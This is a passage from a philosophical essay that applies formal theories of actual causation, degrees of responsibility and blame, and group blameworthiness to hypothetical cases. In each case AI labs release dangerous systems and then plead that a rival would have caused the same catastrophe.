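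The definition also deals with the engineers who delayed A's attack from Monday to Tuesday. Halpern and Pearl discuss heavy April rain that prevents a forest fire in May, so that the forest burns in June instead. In their model, the rain is a cause of the fire being in June but not of there being a fire. Likewise, the engineers caused the catastrophe to happen on Tuesday rather than Monday, but did not cause the catastrophe. The same is true of the office worker whose exposed password saved A's system a day.

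### When a release is only part of a cause

In Simultaneous, the equation is C = A or B, and both releases happen. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, we can set B to 0, and the catastrophe then depends on A. The same holds with A and B swapped, so both releases are causes.

The 2015 version doesn't allow this, because B did release. With B held at 1, the catastrophe happens whatever A does. To prevent it, we have to change A and B together, so the cause is the pair of releases, and each release is part of that cause.

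In Surplus, D stands for lab C's release, since C already stands for the catastrophe. The catastrophe happens if at least two of A, B and D are 1. Under the older versions, we can set D to 0 and leave B at 1, which makes the catastrophe depend on A. The same method works for the other two releases. Under the 2015 version, changing one release still leaves two, so the catastrophe still happens, but changing any two prevents it. Each pair of releases is therefore a cause, and every lab's release is part of two such pairs.

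| Case | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | A and B are each causes | A and B together are a cause |
| Standby rival | A is a cause | A is a cause |
| Late rival | A is a cause | A is a cause |
| Surplus | A, B and C are each causes | Each pair of releases is a cause |

The 2015 version is close to the group test, but it also lets us hold actual facts fixed. In Standby rival and Late rival, we can hold fixed that B's system did no damage, so the smallest group is A alone rather than A and B.

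Lab A could try to rely on the 2015 version in Simultaneous and Surplus. It could correctly say that its release was not a cause in Halpern's technical sense, then add that nobody is responsible for a harm they did not cause. But every other lab could make the same denial, as could each of Schaffer's two vandals.

Halpern doesn't intend this reading. He writes that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his 2015 version. He also proves that any part of a cause under that version is a cause under both older ones. The distinction between a cause and part of a cause is still useful for separating a case where either lab's system was enough from one where the catastrophe needed both. If it needed both, each release is a cause by itself, and neither lab has an excuse even under the but-for test.

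Still, being part of a cause can mean very little. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has changed his mind and never adds the poison. The antidote did nothing, but together with the assassin's restraint it is a cause of the man's survival, so it is part of a cause. A might compare its release to the antidote.

We can answer this by adding variables for how the harm came about. In Simultaneous, let one variable be 1 if only A's system attacks, a second if only B's does, and a third if both do. The catastrophe happens if any of the three is 1. Both systems attacked, so the first two variables were 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove A's release, the third becomes 0 too, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. A's release is now a cause by itself, and so is B's. Halpern describes a forest fire started by lightning and a dropped match in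 this way, and considers the result a feature. Investigators could find evidence in the labs' records of what these variables describe, whereas there was never any poison for the antidote to work on.

### Does whoever chooses the variables choose the verdict?

The same technique can help lab A. Suppose its lawyers add only the variable for an attack by A's system alone, and write that the catastrophe happens if B releases or A's system attacks alone. That statement is true, and the catastrophe still happens in the same combinations of releases as before. But under all three versions of the definition, B is now a cause by itself and A is not even part of a cause. Lab B's lawyers could do the reverse to make A the cause instead.

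In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) worried that adding variables to a model while keeping all the old relations might make the answer to whether something is a cause alternate between yes and no. This happens in Simultaneous under the 2005 version, where A's release is a cause in the simplest model, stops being one when we add the variable for A attacking alone, and becomes one again when we add the other two variables.

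In Standby rival, A's lawyers have a more persuasive argument. Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If the model has a single variable for which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival under any version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. A could argue that its release likewise determined only which lab's system brought on the catastrophe.

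Flipping the switch becomes a cause of the train's arrival if the model has separate variables for "the train took the left track" and "the train took the right track", because we can then hold the left-hand variable at 0. This model has the same structure as the one that made A a cause in Standby rival, once we treat the rival's readiness as background. Most people would say that the engineer didn't cause the train to arrive, so A's lawyers can ask why A is any different.

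Examples like this led Halpern to conclude that there must be more to causality than the equations. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2018) describes a refinement he developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, in which the modeller also ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. A contingency counts only if it produces a world at least as normal as the actual one. A world in which the switch points left but the train doesn't take the left track is less normal than the actual one, so flipping the switch is no longer a cause. A's lawyers would argue that a world in which A holds back and a ready rival still doesn't launch is just as abnormal.

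But normality in this sense covers moral rules, conventions and legal standards, such as what a reasonable person would do, as well as what usually happens. A world in which neither lab releases a dangerous system meets those standards better than the actual one. The rival's managers could also have decided not to launch, whereas a train has no choice about which track it takes. To get the result it wants, A has to treat a rival's recklessness as normal. It would also need evidence that the rival was going to launch, which would bring back the factual dispute that the plain definition avoided.

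Halpern offers no rule for weighing what usually happens against what ought to happen. He admits that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing how to rank the worlds, and that this freedom makes a particular model harder to justify.

A modeller can also decide the outcome by choosing what to treat as background, because only endogenous variables can be causes. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, where the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. If the model has variables for the other 99, their failure to treat him is also a cause of his illness, just as everyone's failure to watch the trains was a cause in Fumerton and Kress's example. Leaving those doctors out seems sensible. But A's lawyers could also treat the labs' releases as background, like the oxygen in a forest fire, and include variables only for the power company's mistakes, so that no lab could be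 a cause.

Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can give opposite answers, and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug." They think the argument should be about which model better represents the world, and point out that people already argue about this in court.

This reply is fair when applied to the labs' tricks, because each has a flaw that the other side can point to. A modeller who drops B from Standby rival leaves out the fact that the rival never launched. The lawyers who clear A in Simultaneous would have to explain why their model has a variable for A attacking alone but none for B attacking alone. The single variable for whose system acts treats two companies' decisions as one event, so nobody can use it to ask what would have happened if both had held back.

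However, the definition can't settle such arguments, because it doesn't include a test for a good model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, ask what makes a model appropriate, and Halpern doubts that there is always one right answer. An expert witness who tells a court only that A is a cause under "the Halpern–Pearl definition" has therefore left out the list of variables, which is part of the finding. The court should ask for reasons for each variable.

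### Dyrkolbotn's criticism

A different complaint is that the definition sometimes goes wrong even when everyone agrees on the model. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) accepts that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, but objects to how the definition reaches that verdict. To exclude Billy, we have to imagine that he throws, Suzy doesn't and his rock still misses. The model's equations make that impossible, because Billy never misses an intact bottle. In Standby rival, we similarly imagine a rival that is ready, has no competitor in its way and still stays out, which contradicts the equation for B.

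This doesn't help lab A. Dyrkolbotn allows such departures from the equations when we are investigating particular facts, and is inclined to think that the railway switch is a cause of the train's arrival. He thinks a better reason for excluding Billy is that BH = 0 is evidence that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. His principle is "preemption requires proof", meaning that a possible cause counts as a cause unless some other variable, not itself a cause, shows that something blocked it.

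In Late rival, HB = 0 would be that proof for lab B. If the logs were lost and nobody could establish the value of HB, B's release would count as a cause alongside A's, so lab B would have good reason to keep its records. A's release would count as a cause either way.

The 2015 version violates this principle when contributions are unequal. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given nothing, she alone is a cause, and Jane is not part of one. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane and Julie are a joint cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie could have done instead, and nothing in the example indicates that Julie's poison blocked Jane's.

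The same could happen to labs whose systems differ in power. Suppose A's system seizes a third of the grid's computers and B's seizes the other two thirds, and that seizing two thirds is enough to bring the grid down. A is part of a cause if B's only alternative was a limited release that would have seized one third, but not if B could have held back completely. Yet the start-up that seized 1% of the computers, alongside three large labs with 33% each, is part of a cause, because the grid would have survived if the start-up and any one of the large labs had both held back.

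The older versions have a similar weakness. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the older versions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped an amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if the larger one could only have dumped 0 or 100. Halpern says the right answer isn't clear, and suggests that degrees of responsibility and blame may handle such cases better.

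Dyrkolbotn also gives a counterexample to both the 2005 and 2015 versions. Jane poisons Bob, and June and Julie each give him an antidote without knowing about the other. One antidote would have saved him, but two together act like a dose of poison, and he dies. Under both versions, June and Julie caused his death and Jane did not. The same result follows if A's system attacks the grid and two engineers independently install patches, either of which would have stopped the attack alone, but which together do the same damage as the attack. Under both versions, the engineers caused the collapse and A's release did not. Dyrkolbotn objects that the mere possibility of preventing a harm shouldn't clear someone who contributed to it.

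## Calculating a lab's degree of responsibility and blame

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, lab A's release counts as a cause whether A was the only lab to release or one of ten. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* distinguishes such cases by degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes to other variables that would make the harm depend on the act. An act that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

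Their example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr B beats Mr G 11–0, no single vote was decisive. But if five of Mr B's voters had switched sides, he would have won 6–5, and each of his remaining votes would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility for the 11–0 victory is 1/6. If Mr B actually wins 6–5, k is 0, and each of his six voters has a degree of 1. Mr G's five voters have a degree of 0 because they didn't cause Mr B's victory.

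A variable counts towards k only if it is changed from its actual value. The calculation therefore requires the 2001 or 2005 version of the definition, since the 2015 version doesn't allow changes to the other variables and would leave nothing to count.

### Results in the four cases

Suppose n labs release and any q of them are enough to cause the catastrophe. The catastrophe depends on A's release only if A and exactly q − 1 other labs release, so n − q of the others would have to hold back. A's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(n − q + 1). This is 1/2 in both Simultaneous, where n is 2 and q is 1, and Surplus, where n is 3 and q is 2. If n labs release at once and each system is enough alone, each lab's degree is 1/n.

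| Case | Lab A's degree | Other labs' degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1/2 | B: 1/2 |
| Standby rival | 1, or 1/2 if we rule out restraint by a ready rival | B: 0 |
| Late rival | 1, or 1/2 if we rule out a failure of B's system | B: 0 |
| Surplus | 1/2 | B and C: 1/2 each |

### Could the standby rival have held back?

In Standby rival, the catastrophe depends on A's release if we hold B's inaction fixed. B did not in fact act, so k is 0 and A's degree of responsibility is 1.

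To get this result, we have to imagine that A holds back and the rival is ready but does not deploy. A's lawyers will say that this is unrealistic. Chockler and Halpern allow for such objections by letting the modeller restrict the test to allowable settings, which are combinations of values that are reasonable to consider.

They apply the idea to Suzy and Billy. Suzy's degree is 1 if we may suppose that she doesn't throw, Billy does and his rock misses. If we rule that setting out because Billy never misses an intact bottle, we have to suppose that he doesn't throw, which is one change, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. (Elsewhere in the paper they give Suzy 1/2 without qualification, and once "0 or 1/2", but the figures of 1 and 1/2 follow from their definition.)

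The same reasoning applies to A. If restraint by a ready rival isn't allowable, we have to suppose that the rival wasn't ready. That is one change, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

The replacement claim enters the calculation here. A judge can find that A's release was a cause without opening B's files, but may need them to decide whether A's degree of responsibility is 1 or 1/2. The setting in which B stays out is allowable if B could reasonably have stayed out, even if A shows that B would have deployed. For example, if B's board had approved the launch by five votes to four, A might be right about what B would have done, but it would still be reasonable to consider a world in which one director voted the other way.

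Other evidence could support the setting, such as a regulator with the power to block B's launch, or test results that had already made B's managers hesitate. OpenAI dropped a planned release in September 2026, which shows that a lab can hold back a model it had intended to sell. A would have a better case for ruling out restraint by B if B had set its system to be published automatically and nobody could stop it.

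A's position gets worse if the judge also counts moral and legal standards as part of normality, as Halpern does, because refusing to release a dangerous system meets those standards.

A's lawyers might go further and treat B's readiness as a background fact that nobody may change. If the judge also rules out the possibility that B holds back, the catastrophe doesn't depend on A in any remaining setting. A's release is then not a cause, and its degree of responsibility is 0. A would have a complete excuse because the model holds fixed both of B's decisions, to get ready and to launch.

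If A has m ready rivals and all of them could have held back, A's degree of responsibility is still 1. If none of them could have held back, we have to suppose that all m were unready, and the degree falls to 1/(m+1), which is 1/6 with five rivals and 1/100 with 99. If two of the five could not have held back but the other three could, only those two count, and A's degree is 1/3.

The disputed setting is harder to defend in Late rival. It requires B's system to do nothing when released against an undamaged grid, although we assumed that the system was certain to bring the grid down. In Standby rival, the disputed setting only requires B's managers to change their minds, which they could do. A judge could therefore consistently give A a degree of 1 in Standby rival and 1/2 in Late rival.

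The figure of 1/2 in Simultaneous has a similar weakness. In the more detailed model, which has separate variables for each system attacking alone and for a joint attack, the catastrophe depends on A's release without any other change, so A's degree of responsibility is 1. To get back to 1/2, we have to rule out a world in which B releases its system and no attack follows.

### Blame under uncertainty

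Calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing all the relevant facts, but a lab deciding whether to release its system doesn't know what its rivals are about to do. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. We multiply the degree of responsibility in each possible situation by its probability, then add up the results.

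In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but no marksman knows which rifle is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

A hypothetical lab knows that its release would be catastrophic. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will release an equivalent system at the same time, a 30% chance that a rival is standing by, and a 20% chance that there is no such rival.

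| Situation | Probability | Degree if a ready rival could hold back | Degree if it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous release | 50% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Standby rival | 30% | 1 | 1/2 |
| No rival | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| **Degree of blame** | | **0.75** | **0.60** |

The first total is 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.20, and the second is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.20. The release would pass the but-for test only in the situation with no rival, so the lab has a 20% chance of being a but-for cause. Someone who measured blame by that chance would assign the lab far less blame.

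The two sides of the dispute about allowable settings give totals of 0.6 and 0.75, a difference of 0.15. If the judge thinks there is an even chance that the standby rival could have held back, we can average the two totals to get 0.675.

A real lab would rarely know that its release would be catastrophic. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its system is misaligned, in which case any rival's system would be too. In the other 90% of cases there is no catastrophe, so the lab's degree of responsibility is zero. Its degree of blame is therefore a tenth of what it was, either 0.075 or 0.060, and its chance of being a but-for cause is 2%.

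If each system instead has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the rivals hardly matter. When A's system is misaligned, a rival's system is probably safe, so the catastrophe usually depends on A. A's chance of being a but-for cause rises to 9.2%. Its degree of blame is 0.0975 if a ready rival could hold back and 0.096 if not.

The degree of blame leaves out the size of the harm, so someone who took a similar risk of breaking a window would also get 0.075. The low figure doesn't make the lab's fault minor, since a 10% chance of killing everyone is plainly a terrible risk to take.

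A's degree of blame also changes once the catastrophe has happened. If the flaw is shared, the catastrophe shows that A's system was misaligned, and the degree of blame goes back up to 0.75 or 0.60. If investigators then establish exactly what the rivals were doing, no uncertainty remains and the degree of blame equals the degree of responsibility. Halpern recommends using the earlier beliefs to decide whether to act, and the later ones to judge blame given what happened.

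### What the lab should have believed

A lab could lower its degree of blame by avoiding evidence that its system is dangerous. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 if it is calculated from his actual beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that he should have known about the danger, which is well documented, and checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high if it is calculated from the beliefs he would have had after doing so.

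Suppose lab A skipped its usual tests and put the chance of misalignment at 1%, when the tests would have raised its estimate to 60%. Suppose also that its beliefs about rivals were reasonable and that a ready rival could have held back. Its degree of blame is then 0.0075 based on its actual beliefs, but 0.45 based on the beliefs it should have had.

A careless belief about one rival makes less difference than a careless belief about safety. If A was certain that its system would be catastrophic and wrongly certain that one rival would release at the same moment, its degree of blame would be 0.50 instead of 0.75. One imagined rival can't lower the figure below 0.50, whereas a lab that convinces itself that its system is safe can lower it to 0. Many imagined rivals could bring it close to 0.

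A lab's beliefs can be hard to establish afterwards. Halpern notes that companies often try to hide what they knew, for example by deleting emails. A judge who asks what a competent lab would have believed relies less on such emails, but needs expert evidence about which tests were standard at the time.

A lab can have a high degree of blame without having done any damage. Lab B in Late rival might have committed to its launch date before A's system did its damage, believing that its own system would cause a catastrophe. B's degree of blame, judged by its beliefs at the time of that commitment, could be close to A's, although its degree of responsibility is 0. The same is true of a marksman who wrongly believes that he has the live bullets.

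### Degrees are not shares

Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so a lab with a degree of 1/2 would misread the measure if it said that it was only half responsible and that the other half belonged to somebody else. The degrees of the eleven voters at 1/6 each add up to 11/6, those of the six decisive voters in the 6–5 election to 6, and those of the three labs in Surplus to 3/2. In Simultaneous the degrees happen to add up to 1, which makes the mistake easy to make.

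In Standby rival, if restraint isn't allowable, A has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, B has 0, and nobody has the other half. With 99 rivals that could not have held back, A has 1/100 and everyone else has 0, so there is almost no responsibility to assign for a catastrophe that one company's system brought about.

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility", because it measures how close an act was to being decisive. One use they have in mind is engineering. If any one of three components can do a job and all three do it, each has a degree of 1/3 for the result, and the system can survive the failure of any two. A low degree is a sign of safe redundancy in such a system, but among AI labs it can mean that several companies were each ready to cause a catastrophe.

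Every additional rival lowers A's degree of responsibility, though A has done nothing different and the world is no safer. Halpern mentions an alternative formula, 1/2ᵏ, that some people find more intuitive, but it would make the problem worse. If nine other labs released at the same time, A's degree would be 1/512 instead of 1/10.

The dilution is smaller if the rivals depend on a common source. Suppose nine labs could release only because A had published its methods. A single change, A keeping its methods secret, would remove all nine rivals and make the catastrophe depend on A's release, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 instead of 1/10. It is also 1/2 if one government could have stopped all nine with a single order that it failed to give. A lab that claims the smaller figure therefore has to show that its rivals were independent of one another as well as of the lab itself.

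The measure also ignores differences in size. In the earlier variant of Surplus, with three large labs at 33% each and a start-up at 1%, all four have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The start-up becomes decisive if one large lab holds back, and each large lab becomes decisive if the start-up holds back.

Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the variables to deal with unequal contributions. The degree is then the act's weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight we have to change. If we use the percentages as weights, the start-up's degree is 1/34, or about 0.03, and each large lab's is 33/34, or about 0.97. These figures fit the case much better, but someone has to choose the weights. The number of computers seized is an obvious choice for an attack on a power grid, but it is less clear what to count if one system planned the attack and another carried it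 out.

### Dividing the causal contribution

In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) propose a measure that does give shares. They accept that a single act either is or isn't a cause, but argue that we can count how often it is one. They list every set of actual acts that was sufficient for the harm and count the sets in which a given agent's act was necessary. The agent's share is that count divided by the total for all the agents, so the shares add up to 1.

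In Simultaneous, each lab's release is necessary only to the set that contains it alone, so each lab scores one out of two, a share of 1/2. Likewise, in Braham and van Hees's example, three firms each dump enough toxin in a river to kill all the fish, and each firm's share is 1/3.

The two measures differ in Surplus. Each lab is necessary to two of the three sufficient pairs, so each scores two out of a total of six, a share of 1/3. Each lab's share would also be 1/3 if the catastrophe had required all three labs. The degree of responsibility, however, is 1/2 for each lab in Surplus and would be 1 if all three were necessary. Equal shares hide this difference, though a lab whose restraint would have prevented the catastrophe surely had a better reason to hold back than one whose restraint would have changed nothing.

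On the other hand, shares are less sensitive to how companies are organised. Suppose labs A, B and C each release a system at the same time, and each system is enough alone to cause the harm. If B and C had merged but still released both systems, then with one variable per company, A's degree of responsibility would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, even though A had no part in the merger. Braham and van Hees avoid this by splitting each company's conduct into separate acts, so the merged company's share is 2/3 and A's stays at 1/3.

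They treat quantities similarly, as bundles of equal units. In the start-up example, each 1% of the computers counts as a unit, and all 100 units play the same role. The start-up's share is 1% and each large lab's is 33%.

In Standby rival, A's release is the only release, so A's share is 1 however many rivals were waiting. In Late rival, A's share is also 1 if we have already excluded B's release because its system did no damage. Braham and van Hees don't claim that these shares measure responsibility, which also depends on things like authority and how voluntary an act was. They add that responsibility need not add up to 1.

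### Blaming the labs as a group

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) starts from a measure close to the lab's excuse. Under this measure, proposed earlier by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, an agent's blameworthiness depends on how much the agent believed an alternative act would lower the chance of the harm, and is reduced if the alternative was burdensome. The lab in the earlier table believed that holding back would lower the chance of catastrophe from 100% to 80%, so its blameworthiness is at most 0.20, which is also its chance of being a but-for cause.

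In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, because he rightly believed that his own restraint would make almost no difference. But the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group and ask what its members could have achieved by coordinating, and at what cost. The group's blameworthiness is

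δ × (N − c)/N

where δ is how much coordination would have lowered the probability of the harm, c is the extra cost of coordinating, and N sets how heavily cost counts. If there are several ways to coordinate, we use the one that gives the highest figure. Fishermen with no common language might have a blameworthiness near 0. If they could easily have agreed on fines, it would be high.

They divide the result among the members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. We imagine the members joining the group one at a time, work out how much each adds to the group's blameworthiness, and average each member's contribution over every possible order. This is the only method that divides the whole amount, doesn't depend on the members' names, and never lowers someone's share for adding more to every group. The philosopher David Cooper would object to dividing the whole amount, since he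 argued in 1968 that collective responsibility can't always be split up, just as no ingredient has its own fraction of a stew's flavour.

Two labs in Simultaneous that both know what their systems will do can prevent the catastrophe together but not alone. If an agreement would cost a tenth of N, the group's blameworthiness is 0.9. The first lab to join the group adds nothing and the second adds 0.9, so averaging over the two orders gives each lab 0.45. Each lab's share would be 0.5 if coordination were free and 0 if it were impossible, in which case the excuse would succeed completely.

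The excuse therefore depends on whether the labs could have agreed. Antitrust law and the difficulty of checking on a rival would count as costs of agreeing. Lost revenue would too, but a lab shouldn't be excused just because it values its revenue highly, and a court could use society's view of the costs instead.

A lab with more influence gets more of the blame. Suppose A could have paused first, with a 40% chance that B would follow, and that A's blameworthiness alone is 0.4 after costs. B has no such influence, so its blameworthiness alone is 0, and the pair's is still 0.9. A adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.9 if it joins second, for an average of 0.65. B adds nothing if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, for an average of 0.25.

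Expecting others to do the wrong thing can even increase blame. In another example by Friedenberg and Halpern, a committee of seven needs four yes votes to pass a bill that everyone wants passed, but five members vote no. Members could have pressured one another to vote yes. A member who thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes has a blameworthiness of about 0.073. If the estimate is 40% and the options and costs are the same, blameworthiness rises to about 0.125, because the group had more reason to act. It would fall again if the colleagues were so unlikely to vote yes that pressure could hardly help.

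The measure gives poor results when only one lab's system does the damage. In Standby rival, preventing the catastrophe required both A and B to hold back, so with free coordination the measure assigns each lab 1/2, even though B released nothing.

| Case | Share of causal contribution | Divided group blameworthiness, if coordination is free |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | A and B: 1/2 each | A and B: 1/2 each |
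| Standby rival | A: 1, B: 0 | A and B: 1/2 each |
| Late rival | A: 1, B: 0 | A and B: 1/2 each |
| Surplus | A, B and C: 1/3 each | A, B and C: 1/3 each |

All three measures give each lab 1/2 in Simultaneous, and 1/n if n labs release at once and each system is enough alone, so each additional lab that releases lowers the figure. Rivals that merely stand by leave A's causal share at 1, and they also leave its degree of responsibility at 1 if those rivals could have held back.

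### Do people judge responsibility this way?

The psychologists David Lagnado, Tobias Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan have tested whether people's judgements follow the formula. Halpern cites a 2010 experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado as evidence that people do something like counting the changes needed to make an act decisive. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado argued in 2012 that people also consider how many ways there are to make it decisive.

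If so, people should judge A differently in Simultaneous and Surplus, though A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in both. A becomes decisive in Simultaneous only if B holds back, but in Surplus if either B or C does, so people might hold A more responsible in Surplus.

In a 2013 paper, the three researchers distinguished how close a person came to being decisive, judged after the event (pivotality), from how important the person's contribution looked beforehand (criticality). Both affected people's judgements of responsibility. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) use this distinction to explain why bystanders feel less responsible in a crowd. If nobody helps a victim, every bystander is pivotal, because any of them could have changed the outcome, and the formula gives each a degree of 1. But the more bystanders there are, the less critical each one seems beforehand, since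 one helper is enough.

In a race between labs where any one system is enough to cause the harm, the harm is avoided only if every lab holds back. Each lab's restraint is therefore critical, however many labs there are. If people give this enough weight, their ratings of each lab's responsibility might fall more slowly than 1/n as the number of labs, n, grows.

Wu and Gerstenberg tested whether replaceability affects judgments of responsibility. In one of their scenarios, a village needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor to build a ship, and might have three spare carpenters but only one spare tailor. Across three experiments, they varied how many replacements there were, how likely each was to be available and how likely the original worker was to need replacing. Participants assigned less responsibility to people who would have been easier to replace.

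The result suggests that people might blame a lab less if it had many standby rivals, assigning it a degree of responsibility closer to 1/(m+1) than to a constant 1. But the experiments covered only successes. People who give a replaceable carpenter less credit for a ship may not give a replaceable lab less blame for a catastrophe, especially if the lab broke its own safety rules.

Some evidence covers harmful acts, though it concerns people's own choices. Wu and Gerstenberg describe an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which more participants were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Each trader could think that somebody else would make the deal anyway. That thought may make people more willing to do harm, as well as giving them an excuse afterwards.

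## Deciding whether a replaceable lab is morally responsible

We can't tell whether a lab did wrong just from knowing that its release was a cause, or that its degree of responsibility was 1/2. Chockler and Halpern say that their measures leave out intentions and alternative actions "by design". In one of their examples, a child pokes a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but his degree of blame may well be 0. They also consider President Truman, who was certainly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether he did something morally reprehensible, we would have to look at what else he could have done and how that might have turned out.

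Lab A can concede that its release was a cause of the harm in all four race cases, skip step 3 of the argument, and argue directly from "the same harm would have happened anyway" to "so we did nothing wrong". Whether that inference works depends on what makes an act wrong.

### Judging the release by its outcome

If only outcomes matter, we have to compare what happened when A released its system with what would have happened if it had held back. If the same people would have died at the same time either way, their deaths can't make the release wrong. A can add that holding back would have meant its staff losing their jobs and its investors their money, and it seems odd to demand that sacrifice when the victims would have died anyway.

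The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He was sympathetic to judging acts by their outcomes and didn't dismiss the argument, but he thought people applied it too widely.

In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits then begin to worry about the harm they are doing, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has made no difference to anybody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

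Glover argues that when a harm comes in degrees, each person who adds to it is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody could detect that fraction. He didn't apply this to harms with a sharp threshold, such as losing an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who already has enough to win changes nothing.

The power grid in the Surplus case fails once two thirds of its computers are lost. The third lab's system makes no difference to whether the grid fails, so Glover's principle doesn't count against releasing it. Many catastrophes have no such sharp threshold. If each additional system killed more people, A's release would have made the outcome worse, whatever B and C did.

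Glover also insisted on counting side effects. A refusal that doesn't prevent the main harm may still influence other people. A lab that releases a dangerous system makes it easier for the next lab to do the same. Refusing and explaining why may give a regulator the evidence it needs. A has to show that its refusal would have had no useful effects of this kind.

Uncertainty is a bigger obstacle. Suppose A is 99% sure that a rival would cause the same catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. Because of the remaining 1%, A's release adds 80 million expected deaths, far more than any product could justify. A lab that cares only about outcomes therefore needs to be almost certain about its rival to use the excuse, and evidence about rivals is rarely that good. If the rival's files later prove that it would have released, A's decision made the outcome no worse, but A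 had no right to assume that when it decided.

### Harm that labs do together

Derek Parfit, in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of each separate act. In his first case, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither X nor Y left him worse off than he would otherwise have been, so if we consider only their separate effects, neither harmed him. Parfit thought this conclusion absurd.

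His solution was that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone makes nobody worse off. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. In the Simultaneous case, that group is A and B, so both labs act wrongly.

In Parfit's second case, X tricks the man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully, but Y kills him painlessly before the poison takes effect. The Late rival case has the same structure, with A in Y's position and B in X's. Parfit held that X and Y together harm the man. When we used a similar group test to look for causes, it wrongly included a lab whose system did no damage. That mistake matters less for blame, because B did everything it could to bring about the catastrophe and was merely too slow.

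A third case gives some labs a real defence. X again poisons the man. Y can save another person's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y does it because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit thought Y acts rightly. If X hadn't used the poison, Y wouldn't have killed anyone, so the smallest group who could have prevented the death is X alone.

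To claim Y's position, A would have to show that it released only because B was about to. It would also have to show that its release did some good comparable to saving a life, such as giving people time to reach shelter. Selling subscriptions wouldn't count. Finally, B's decision must not have depended on A. If B was hurrying only because of A, then A could have prevented the catastrophe by leaving the race early enough, so it isn't like someone who arrived after the poison had been drunk.

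Parfit also considered groups whose members each add too little to notice. He said that each member acts wrongly under certain conditions, one of which is that each believes enough of the others will act. A lab that uses the excuse gives this same belief as a reason why it is not to blame. On Parfit's view, a lab that knows its rivals are about to release knows that it is joining in something that will kill people.

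Someone who judges each act by its own outcome will still ask what A's restraint would have achieved if B was going to release anyway. Parfit's principle doesn't resolve this objection, because it implies that A acted wrongly even though the victims would still have died if A had done the right thing.

### What if every lab can say the same?

In Simultaneous, A and B point to each other. In Surplus, each of the three labs points to the other two. If the excuse is valid, it creates what philosophers call a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for a catastrophe that several labs knowingly brought about.

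The objection is powerful, but it doesn't expose a contradiction. Both labs' claims in Simultaneous are true, since each would have caused the catastrophe without the other, and terrible events such as earthquakes can happen without anyone being responsible. But people made this catastrophe, and each of them knew the danger and could have chosen differently. A moral theory that doesn't count any of their choices as wrong is missing something.

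The responsibility void also affects how labs behave. If every lab knows in advance that the others' releases will excuse its own, each has less reason to hold back, so it becomes more likely that another lab would have deployed the system anyway.

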